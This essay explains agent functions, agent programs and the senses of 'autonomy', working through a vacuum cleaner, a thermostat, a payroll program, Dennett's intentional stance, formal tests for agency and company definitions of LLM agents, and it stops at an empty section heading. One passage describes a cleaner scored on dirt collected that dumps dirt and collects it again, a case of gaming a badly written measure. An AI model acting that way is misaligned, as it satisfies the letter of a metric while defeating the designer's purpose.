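# Abstract Intelligent Agents, the Systems That Implement Them, and Agents That Operate Without Human Intervention

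## Agent functions, agent programs and the meanings of autonomy

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, defines an agent as anything that senses its surroundings through sensors, such as a camera or a keyboard, and acts on them through actuators, such as a motor or a screen (Russell and Norvig, 2020). This deliberately broad definition covers people, robots, thermostats and programs that trade on auction websites. Narrower definitions, such as the one Stan Franklin and Art Graesser gave in the 1990s, are meant to exclude ordinary software. An intelligent agent is, loosely, one that chooses its actions well.

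An *abstract agent* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. It needs no memory, takes no time and never breaks down. An agent can also be a program running on a machine, which has limited memory and speed and can fail. People switch it on, correct it and sometimes rescue it. Descriptions of AI systems often switch from the abstract agent to the machine without saying so, especially when they call a system autonomous, a word with at least three meanings in the literature.

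### The rule and the program

A *percept* is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment. The *environment* is in principle everything outside the agent, though designers usually restrict it to the part that affects the agent's percepts and is affected by its actions. Let P be the set of possible percepts, A the set of actions, and P* the set of all finite sequences of percepts, each a possible history of what the agent has sensed. The *agent function* f: P* → A assigns an action to every possible history.

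The *agent program* is the code that receives percepts one at a time, since the environment supplies nothing else, and returns an action for each. The *architecture* is the machine that runs the code, including its sensors and actuators. Okada's (2025) university lecture slides state that the program runs on the architecture to produce the agent function, f. Russell and Norvig give the formula agent = architecture + program and add that the two have to fit, since a program whose actions include walking needs a machine with legs.

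Their running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right. The sensors deliver two facts, which square the cleaner is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. The cleaner can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise to go to the other square. As a table, it begins like this:

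| History of percepts | Action |
|---|---|
| A clean | move right |
| A dirty | suck |
| B clean | move left |
| B dirty | suck |
| A clean, then A clean | move right |
| A clean, then A dirty | suck |
| … | … |

The table has no end unless someone limits the length of the histories. Three lines of code replace it:

1. If the square is dirty, suck.
2. Otherwise, if the square is A, move right.
3. Otherwise, move left.

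Using only the latest percept reduces the number of cases the program must handle from 4^T, the number of possible histories of T percepts, to four. The two dirty cases also share an action.

The row for "A clean, then A clean" describes a history that should never occur, because a cleaner that finds A clean moves right and should get its next percept from B. The agent function covers it anyway because P* contains every percept sequence, including those that the world as described rules out. Some of these sequences can occur when the machine is less reliable than described. AIMA Exercises' *Intelligent Agents*, the problem set that accompanies the textbook, includes a version in which sucking fails a quarter of the time, so "A dirty, then A dirty" becomes an ordinary history. The three-line program responds by sucking again, and on average it needs four attempts for every three squares it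 cleans.

Several of the AIMA Exercises concern the relationship between agent functions and agent programs. Different programs can implement the same function. For example, a table and a three-line rule can produce the same behavior. But no program can implement a function whose correct action depends on whether an arbitrary computer program, given in the percepts, would ever halt, because Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. The feasible functions are a smaller class still, containing only those that some program on a given machine can carry out in time. If a chess program searches until its clock runs out, a faster machine lets it search further and may change its move, so the agent function depends on both the program and the machine.

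How good an agent function is depends on a *performance measure*, an outside standard that scores its results. Russell and Norvig show that if the measure awards one point per clean square per time step over 1,000 steps, the sensors are reliable, and clean floors stay clean, no other agent has a higher expected score than the three-line cleaner. If the measure also subtracts a point for every move, the cleaner loses one of the two points it earns per step once both squares are clean, because it keeps moving between them. A better function stops at that point. A program that looks only at the latest percept can't implement this function, because the agent must respond to "A clean" by moving at first and by staying still later, so the program has to store some information from earlier steps.

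Limited memory is often why a machine doesn't follow its abstract rule exactly. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* calls the abstract rule a *transduction* and its implementation a *controller*. It explains that a transduction can't be implemented directly because a machine has access only to its current percept and whatever it has stored. Their example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Under its main rule, the program orders four dozen rolls when fewer than five dozen are left and today's price is under 90% of the 20-day average. A controller that follows this rule exactly stores 20 prices. The chapter also describes a controller that uses less memory by storing a single running estimate of the average and moving it a twentieth of the way toward each new price.

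Poole and Mackworth point out that the controller that keeps a running estimate does not compute the true average. This can change an order. Suppose there are three dozen rolls in the cupboard, and the price was $2 for months, then fell to $1 and stayed there for 20 days. The true 20-day average is $1, so today's price is no bargain and a controller using that average orders nothing. The running estimate is still about $1.36. Today's price is below 90 percent of that, which is $1.22, so the controller using the estimate orders four dozen rolls.

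### A table that nobody can build

The most direct way to turn a function into a program is to store the whole table. The code is trivial: add the new percept to the stored history, find the matching row, return the action. If the table is right, this program carries out the agent function exactly. The trouble is the number of rows. An agent that receives T percepts in its lifetime needs a row for every history of length 1, of length 2 and so on up to T, which makes

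|P| + |P|² + … + |P|^T

rows, the sum of |P|^t for t from 1 to T. For the vacuum cleaner |P| is 4, and ten steps already require (4^11 − 4)/3 = 1,398,100 rows. Each further step roughly quadruples the number. By step 133 the table has more than 10^80 rows, and the observable universe has fewer atoms than that. For the cleaner's full 1,000 steps it needs about 10^602. Two squares and a dirt sensor are enough to put the table out of reach.

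The textbook makes the point with bigger examples. A table for chess needs at least 10^150 rows. For an automated taxi with a single camera, the 2010 edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* assumes 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits of color per pixel and 30 frames a second, and says the table for an hour's driving would have over 10^250,000,000,000 rows. One frame holds 640 × 480 × 24 = 7,372,800 bits, so there are 2^7,372,800 possible frames, and an hour contains 108,000 frames. The full-hour histories account for nearly all the rows, and there are 2^(7,372,800 × 108,000) = 2^796,262,400,000 of them. Multiplying that exponent by 0.30103 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) gives about 10^239,700,000,000. The printed exponent is therefore about 4% too high and the word "over" is wrong, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The 2020 edition assumes a camera of 1080 by 720 pixels and gives a table of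 over 10^600,000,000,000 rows, which is rounded down from about 10^606,700,000,000. Eight cameras, which Russell and Norvig now call typical, would multiply the exponent by eight.

Even with enough storage, no designer would have time to fill in the rows, and no agent could learn them all from experience. *The Vacuum World*, a Python notebook that accompanies the textbook, contains a table-driven cleaner with ten rows, while a complete table for up to three percepts has 84. The ten rows are enough until the cleaner has found both squares clean. If it starts on a clean square A and then finds B clean as well, the table has no action for its second step, whereas the short program in the same notebook would move left.

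A short program can replace a table only if the function has a pattern. A table for ten steps of vacuuming has 1,398,100 rows, and each row can hold any of four actions, so there are 4^1,398,100 different agent functions. A machine with n bits of storage can hold at most 2^n different programs, so a machine with fewer than 2,796,200 bits (about 350 kilobytes) cannot implement some of these functions. Most of the 4^1,398,100 functions have no pattern, and nobody would want them. Russell and Norvig hope that short programs can produce the useful ones, as they do for square roots. Engineers looked up square roots in printed tables until the 1970s, when calculators replaced the tables with a few lines of code for Newton's method, which repeatedly improves a guess (for the square root of 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142). Russell and Norvig expect AI to do the same for intelligent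 behavior in general.

### Three meanings of autonomy

The table and the three lines of code don't show whether a person is on hand to intervene. The word "autonomous" is supposed to indicate this, but writers use it to mean different things.

Autonomy, in the sense closest to everyday use, means *operating without human intervention*. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* calls autonomy a tricky concept to tie down, but takes it to mean that agents act without the intervention of humans or other systems and control both their internal state and their behavior. Recent definitions relax this condition. The university lecture notes *Agents* cite Acharya and colleagues (2025), who define agentic AI as autonomous systems that pursue complex goals with "minimal human intervention", which leaves open how much intervention is allowed. Here, human intervention means any act by which a person approves,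 corrects, helps, stops or repairs an agent after it has started. Setting the goal beforehand does not count, since an agent may run for a year without intervention while pursuing a goal that someone else chose.

Russell and Norvig instead use "autonomy" to mean *relying on experience*. In their 2020 edition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it depends on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning processes. In *Intelligent Agents*, the first edition's version of the chapter, Russell and Norvig (1995) note that the word had also come to mean "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle", and call their own sense stronger. They illustrate their sense with a clock whose maker foresees that the owner will fly from California to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to shift the hands at the right moment. The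 clock adjusts correctly, but the intelligence behind the adjustment seems to be its maker's.

The phrase "learning processes" removes an ambiguity in the 2010 edition, which mentions only percepts. The three-line cleaner in one sense relies heavily on percepts, since it uses one at every step, but its designer wrote every response in advance. The 1995 chapter had already denied all autonomy to an agent that runs on a lookup table because its choices are entirely built in, even though the table is useless without percepts. Autonomy therefore depends on whether experience changes how the agent responds. An agent that doesn't adapt can fail when a built-in assumption is wrong. A dung beetle that loses its ball of dung on the way to the nest still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance, because evolution built in the assumption that the ball is there.

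This kind of autonomy comes in degrees. An agent with no built-in knowledge would have to begin by acting at random, so Russell and Norvig recommend some initial knowledge together with the ability to learn. Learning changes the data the program stores but does not require a new agent function, although the lecture notes *Agents* describe it as modifying the function. Because f takes the whole history, a fixed f can prescribe different actions for a cleaner that has found fresh dirt on B every morning and a cleaner that has not.

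A third meaning is *having goals of one's own*. Wooldridge switches to it without comment when describing the people an agent may have to negotiate with, who are "themselves autonomous, with their own agenda to pursue". According to the 2020 textbook, machines have no desires or preferences of their own, and the performance measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the user. A careless measure can still produce behavior that resembles a private agenda. If a vacuum cleaner is scored on the amount of dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, its best policy is to collect the dirt, dump it on the floor and collect it again, though it is still pursuing the designer's goal exactly as written.

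Variants of the vacuum cleaner show that an agent can be autonomous in one sense but not in others. The three-line cleaner, left alone in its two-square room, works through 1,000 steps without human intervention, but it learns nothing and its goal is the designer's. A second cleaner learns from experience to predict where dirt will reappear, but it cannot move until its owner presses a button, which must be done before each move. A hired hand who follows the same three rules from a card and asks a supervisor before every step works under constant intervention and learns nothing on the job, but has personal goals, such as getting home by six.

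Calling Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy "stronger" was misleading, because a system can rely on experience while under close human control. From here on, *autonomy* without a qualifier means operating without human intervention.

### Four questions for any agent

The formal definition treats an agent's owner as part of the environment. A press of the approval button is a percept, and a function that waits for it is as valid as any other agent function. Other interventions never reach the program. Poole and Mackworth mention a robot's stop button, which the body can respond to without going through the controller. The two-square world omits the job of emptying the dust container because it has no container. An abstract description can therefore be correct and still leave out the human work that keeps an agent running.

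Four questions, which apply as well to a thermostat as to a driverless taxi, bring that work and the other gaps into view:

1. What was the abstract description?
2. What did people build?
3. Where did the built system differ from the description?
4. What did people still do?

*The Vacuum World* describes a vacuum cleaner with a function under which it sucks up any dirt in its square and otherwise moves to the other square. The programmers implemented the cleaner as a Python simulation, with no motor or real dust. The table-driven version departs from the function as soon as both squares are clean, because its table has no further rows. A physical robot would depart from it further. Russell and Norvig remark in a footnote that a real robot would be unlikely to have an action called "move right" and would instead have one for spinning its wheels forward, which might not carry it to square B.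 People wrote the cleaner's rule and chose the measure, and the cleaner takes each step only when a reader runs the line of code for it.

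## A thermostat and a payroll program: what counts as an agent

A thermostat switches a furnace on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. A payroll program reads the hours a company's employees worked, calculates their pay after tax and prints the checks. The payroll program is far more complicated, yet only the thermostat is an agent by one of the best-known definitions.

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that senses and acts, which does not distinguish a thermostat from a payroll program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, point out that if a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, every program is an agent. They reviewed ten definitions then in circulation, along with the FAQ of a mailing list on software agents, which deliberately left the term undefined. They asked several times whether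 a payroll program would qualify.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Their own definition breaks down into six conditions:

| Condition | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of an environment | a room, reduced to one number, the temperature | a company and its records |
| It senses that environment | takes the temperature | reads hours and pay rates |
| It acts on it | switches the furnace | prints checks |
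| It does so over time | runs continuously | runs once, then waits |
| It pursues its own agenda | keeps the temperature within a range | produces correct checks, arguably |
| Its actions affect what it senses later | the heat changes the next reading | the checks don't change next month's hours |

The payroll program fails on continuity and on feedback. In Franklin and Graesser's words, it "runs once and then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again", whereas a thermostat runs without anyone calling it. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, adds that the payroll program doesn't really act. The person who runs it produces the checks, just as the carpenter, not the hammer, acts on the nail. Here, *supervised software* means software that, like the payroll program, runs only when a person calls it, or software whose steps a person checks (the term is unrelated to supervised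 learning).

An agent can pursue "its own agenda" without having goals of its own in the sense that people do. Franklin and Graesser accept goals that someone else designed in, and Franklin says the thermostat has a single hardwired drive to keep the temperature within a range.

Both of the payroll program's failures are easy to fix. Suppose the company sets it to start itself on the last day of each month and to store each employee's earnings for the year so far, which the tax calculation needs. It now runs indefinitely, and in February it reads figures it wrote in January. It would meet all six conditions, though few people would think it had become a different kind of thing. Franklin and Graesser expected such trouble and wrote that their definition "must fail around the edges". A system can also stop being an agent without changing, because their definition counts something as an agent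 only relative to an environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark. By the same reasoning, a thermostat stops being an agent when the furnace runs out of oil, since nothing it does then affects its next reading.

A spell-checker that a writer runs on a finished document is an ordinary program, for the same reasons as the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser think that one that monitors the writer's typing and corrects words immediately might well be an agent. Both do the same task, so the task can't be what makes something an agent.

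Franklin and Graesser's example of a genuine software agent is Sumpy, which looked after the files on a Unix computer. It sensed by issuing ordinary Unix commands, such as the one that lists a directory's contents. It wandered from directory to directory, compressed some files, backed up others and put itself to sleep when the computer was busy. Sumpy had a separate layer for each of these four jobs, and Franklin and Graesser count each layer as an agent. They argue that the wandering layer is autonomous even though the compressing layer can suppress its actions, just as a person in jail or in an elevator is still autonomous despite having lost some freedom of movement. That may be so, but then their sense of "autonomous" allows a good deal of outside control.

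Other definitions from the same years classify the thermostat and the payroll program differently. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab required an agent to inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, and to sense and act there autonomously to achieve the goals or perform the tasks its designers gave it. Franklin and Graesser could not tell whether this excludes a payroll program. The thermostat seems the weaker candidate, since a single temperature is hardly a complex environment.

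Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 survey *Intelligent Agents* gives four properties for a weak notion of agency: autonomy, social ability (communicating with other agents or people), reactivity (responding to changes in good time) and pro-activeness (taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal). A thermostat is autonomous and reactive, but it lacks social ability because it has no language, and it isn't pro-active because it only responds to the temperature. Franklin and Graesser wondered about a payroll program with a graphical interface, which might count as social in a primitive way. Jennings and Wooldridge's later, shorter definition no longer requires communication. It defines an agent as a computer system that can act in its environment without outside intervention to meet its design objectives. A digital thermostat meets this definition, and a payroll program probably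 does too, unless it needs a clerk to start it.

### The intentional stance

These disagreements may arise because agency belongs to the description of a system, not to the system itself. Russell and Norvig lean toward this view, calling the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". They remark that someone could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum post about AI safety, recommends debating how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent instead of whether it is one.

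The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to say when it does make sense. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it will no longer work as designed, and only the physical stance is left. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This almost always works on people. It also works on chess computers, which won't take a knight if that would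 lose a rook, and to a modest extent on thermostats.

Dennett considers the objection that the intentional stance works on everything, including the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett answers that this prediction is worthless, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the belief and desire to fit. With people, animals and computers, however, the intentional stance often yields predictions that nobody can get by any other practical means.

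That answer seems to make agency depend on how clever the observer is. Robert Nozick raised this objection with imaginary Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict a stockbroker's every movement from the particles alone. They would no more need the intentional stance for people than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Dennett replies that the Martians would still be missing something, because a broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with any number of different finger movements and vocal vibrations, and the market will respond to all of them alike. The Martians can predict each movement from physics, but they would need to talk of beliefs and desires to pick out what the movements have in common. On this view, people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is a matter of fact.

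John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had already noticed a small pattern of the same kind in thermostats. His *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) distinguishes when ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate from when it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy considers a thermostat that turns the heat on at one degree below its setting, turns it off at one degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribes to it three beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and the goal that the room be OK. He ascribes no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admits that this is of modest benefit for a single thermostat, but across all possible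 thermostats the three beliefs stay much the same while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary.

McCarthy's own heating system shows both what the description is good for and what it leaves out. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each area, and another controlled the furnace. When the upstairs became too hot, the household first guessed that one thermostat mistakenly "believed" the upstairs was cold or that another mistakenly "believed" the water was cold. Neither was true. A valve had stuck, so the signal to stop the water had no effect, and the system couldn't detect or report the failure. The household shut everything off until it cooled, then let both floors warm up together. A plumber came once to find the fault and again to replace the valve. The abstract description includes the signals to the furnace and the changes in room temperature,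 but leaves out the valves and the plumber needed to repair them.

McCarthy still ascribes beliefs to a thermostat with its wires cut, because thinking of it as registering that the room is cold may help someone fix it. The same thermostat is not an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because its actions no longer affect anything it senses. These views are compatible, since McCarthy is asking how to describe a broken part, while Franklin and Graesser are asking what to count as an agent.

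The philosopher John Searle found the exercise absurd. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls McCarthy's thermostat his favorite item in the literature of exaggerated claims for computers. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* objects more carefully, proposing that an intentional description should unify behavior that no single mechanical explanation covers. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and no one chemical explanation covers them all. A simple thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism accounts for everything it does.

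Dennett himself calls the thermostat a degenerate case. Its supposed beliefs need not be about heat, since the same control mechanism, attached to other inputs and outputs, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagines adding an eye that recognizes shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the machine could do and makes it less arbitrary to say that its beliefs concern this particular room. The payroll program is already hard to use for anything except a payroll, but anyone who knows the tax rules can predict its output from the design stance, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing.

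### Can a rock run a thermostat's program?

The lectern is a fairly easy case because it does nothing. A harder objection concerns what it means to run a program. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Searle similarly said that some pattern of molecules in the wall behind him matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. If they are right, nobody needs to build a system to implement an agent program, because any rock already implements it.

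The trick is easy to reproduce with McCarthy's thermostat. If it takes a reading once a minute and gets cold, cold, OK, hot, the furnace is on, on, on, off. A rock lying in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states in the same four minutes. If we label the first three states "on" and the last one "off", the rock has gone through the thermostat's sequence. The same method works for a longer record if we add more labels.

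David Chalmers replied in "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996) that the labels fit only what actually happened. An implementation must also be one that would have behaved correctly under inputs it never received. If the second reading had been hot, the thermostat would have switched the furnace off, but the rock would still have entered the same second state, which is labeled "on". Chalmers's requirement fits the idea of an agent function, which also covers histories that never occur.

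Chalmers conceded that this is not quite enough, because an object containing something like a clock and a dial can satisfy the requirement for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required separate parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. This added condition makes little difference for a thermostat, whose program has almost no parts, but a payroll program stores hours, pay rates and tax codes for each employee, which makes an accidental match in a rock practically impossible. For a similar reason, McCarthy had been confident that two very different sets of beliefs would rarely fit one machine equally well. He compared the problem to a cryptogram, which almost never has two solutions unless it is very short.

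### Comparing two explanations

Dennett never said how to measure whether one stance predicts better than another. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the comparison into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y and considers two families of explanation. A *device* is a rule that maps histories directly to outputs. An *agent* is a goal, plus the assumption that the system mostly chooses whatever serves that goal best. Each family is a weighted mixture of all its members, and each assigns a probability to the outputs that the observer saw, M_d(y|x) for devices and M_g(y|x) for agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

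P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_d(y|x) + M_g(y|x)).

The experiments used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device chose its move based on its previous move (four possibilities) and the kind of square in front of it (six). This gives 24 situations and 4^24, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation won by a factor of more than 250 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation won by more than 900 to 1. The agent explanation also won, by nearly 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away.

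The results depend on which explanations the observer allows. The method has no third category, so it gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92% probability of being a device, although neither family explained its movement well. Another triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one. A device explains this path better if the observer assumes that agents never change goals, but an agent explains it far better if the observer allows occasional changes. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

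They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, following Dennett, because "if the temperature is below the setting, heat" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The two descriptions predict the same behavior, so watching for longer would not separate them. In the version of the theory where each extra bit of description halves an explanation's weight, if the goal took ten more bits to state than the rule, the odds would stay at roughly 1,024 to 1 in favor of the device explanation, no matter how long the thermostat was watched.

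For the payroll program, the calculation should favor the device description. The program could be said to "want" everyone to receive the correct pay, but defining correct pay requires all the tax rules, and those rules already describe the device completely. Orseau and colleagues contrast this with the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing system. Even without search, this purely reactive system plays at a high level. Describing it as a device takes a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while describing it as an agent takes little more than "it wants to win at go". To look like an agent, a system needs both complicated behavior and a simple goal.

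### Swapping the heater for a cooler

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, the method might wrongly classify it as an agent that stops the water. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule it acts by, if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

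Their basic example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, on ice. The mouse chooses left or right and ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and repeats the trial until the mouse has had a chance to learn this. The chances of getting the cheese swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. It also starts choosing left if the experimenter instead changes the ice so that it usually slips the wrong way, with the cheese left as it was.

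In the formal version, each variable in a causal model is paired with a second variable, its *mechanism*, which sets how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism for the cheese is the probability 0.9, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is the mouse's decision rule. The algorithm changes one mechanism at a time and records which others respond. A variable represents a decision if its mechanism responds to changes elsewhere in the right way. To find out what the decision is for, the experimenter cuts a variable off from everything it influences and checks whether the decision rule still responds to that variable. If it does, the agent cares about the variable for its own sake.

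Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room drops to 19, it switches the machine on, the room gets colder, and the machine keeps running. The thermostat does not adapt to the change, so by this test it is not an agent. Its designers, however, would have wired the switch the other way round if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy, once frozen, generally does not count as one.

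Like the thermostat, the payroll program is not an agent alone but is one in combination with the people who made it. If the bank started taking money out of employees' accounts whenever they cashed a check, the program would keep printing checks, but its programmers would rewrite it once they found out. The test therefore removes Franklin and Graesser's contrast between the two artifacts. A thermostat could pass on its own if it tried both switch positions every morning and kept to whichever brought the room closer to its setting.

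This test is stricter than the one Chalmers applied to the rock. An ordinary thermostat responds correctly to temperatures it has never encountered, which is enough for it to implement its program, but it can't respond to a change in what its own switch does. The test also counts a number of people as part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It also fits Russell and Norvig's remark about the self-adjusting clock, whose intelligence seems to belong to its maker. But counting these people makes the test a poor guide to human intervention, because a thermostat may run for years after its designers have stopped working on it.

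*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds its definition of agency for AI systems on this test, and observes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) finds a technical fault in the test. The theory doesn't determine which variables count as mechanisms, and the same causal model can be written with or without them. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds an agent in the version with mechanism variables and none in the version without, although both describe essentially the same situation. Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged a related problem. If a modeler leaves the mouse's reward out of the model, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the mouse's goal. They wrote that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables.

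### Agency relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this concession to every part of the concept of agency. They start from a standard account in which a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these four conditions requires first making a choice that the system doesn't settle.

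An observer can draw the thermostat's boundary around the switch alone or include the furnace. Whether the switch or the person who set the dial is the source of the heating depends on which causal variables the observer puts in the model, as Kenton and colleagues found. Goals are the hardest to determine, because any behavior fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to output 20 degrees, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, in the mathematical study of inferring rewards from behavior, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, since no action is then better than any other. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule connecting them never changes, so whether the thermostat adapts depends on which kind of change the observer counts as adaptation.

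The argument is persuasive that choices are needed, but less persuasive that they are "arbitrary", as Abel and colleagues call them. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame agree on the speed. Some frames are plainly better than others for a given purpose. A frame in which a rock has the goal of being a rock predicts nothing, which was Dennett's complaint about the lectern. Abel and colleagues allow for this when they suggest that frames might be selected for their predictive or explanatory power. They leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim to future work.

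Frames do help with the payroll program. If the boundary encloses only the code, the program is a calculation that somebody runs. Adding the payroll clerk gives a system that runs every month, hears from employees whose checks were wrong and corrects the mistakes the next time. That larger system meets all six of Franklin and Graesser's conditions. People who disagree about whether a piece of software is an agent may have drawn different boundaries, so it helps to ask whether theirs include a person.

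### What companies now call an agent

Current definitions mostly concern systems built on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that the leading companies still emphasize different things in their definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they accomplish their tasks.

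A thermostat fits OpenAI's wording fairly well, and so does a payroll program that starts itself. Neither fits Anthropic's, since neither contains a language model. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* (2024) also separates agents from what it calls workflows. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order in which models and tools do their work, whereas in an agent the model decides. A payroll program that uses a language model to read handwritten timesheets, then runs fixed code to calculate and send the pay, is a workflow. It would be an agent if the company instead told a model to get everyone paid by Friday, and the model decided whether to search the records, query a manager about missing hours or run the calculation again.

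Anthropic's distinction depends on whether the programmer chooses the steps beforehand or the model chooses them as it runs, not on whether humans intervene. The payroll workflow could run every month for a year without anyone touching it, while the payroll agent might have to ask for approval before each payment. OpenAI's term "independently" is closer in meaning to "without human intervention", but it leaves undefined how much help or approval a system may receive and still count as independent.

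Lassiter and Bent avoid a single dividing line. They use the term *agenticness* for the degree to which a system has the characteristics of an agent, and they organize existing tests and metrics under five dimensions:

- **Environmental interaction:** how well the system perceives, understands and affects its surroundings.
- **Learning and adaptation:** whether it improves its performance and modifies its behavior.
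- **Autonomy:** whether it can operate without external guidance.
- **Goal-directed behavior:** whether it can form, understand and achieve objectives.
- **Temporal coherence:** whether its memory, context and intent stay consistent over time.

The thermostat and the payroll program now differ by degree rather than by category. The thermostat is more autonomous than a payroll program that waits for a clerk, and it interacts more closely with its surroundings. Neither learns or forms objectives. The payroll program arguably has more temporal coherence, because its records have to agree from month to month, while a simple thermostat has almost nothing to remember.

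Separate scores are also more informative for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and others hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it might go. A rating for autonomy, separate from ratings for skill or memory, would at least address how much a system does on its own, which is unclear from the word "agent".

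## A mail-sorting machine: the best program for limited hardware

Unlike a thermostat or a payroll program, a mail-sorting machine may have little time for its calculations. It has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives, so a slow, careful reading may come too late to use. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) uses a simulated sorter to illustrate a mathematical account of how abstract agents relate to the machines that run them. Russell and Subramanian ask which program is best for a given machine, rather than which action is best.

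### What a machine can do in time

In their account, time passes in steps. At each step the machine M takes the program l, its stored state and the latest percept, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new stored state and an action. If the program hasn't reached a decision by then, the action may be null, meaning that the agent does nothing. Running l on M with every possible sequence of percepts gives an action for each one. This defines the agent function that l implements on M, written Agent(l, M).

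By this definition a program always implements some function exactly, though perhaps not the one its designer wanted. A program that thinks for a minute before moving implements a function that prescribes sixty seconds of nothing and then a move. The functions that a machine can carry out at all form the set

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that runs on M}.

Some computable functions are not in this set, because the program must return each action at the step where the function specifies it, not just eventually.

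Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer playing chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. A programmer could write a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game and picks the best move. This program would not implement the function that wins the most points, because the percepts in a tournament include the chess clock, and the program would run out of time and lose long before it finished searching.

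### The right answer, too late

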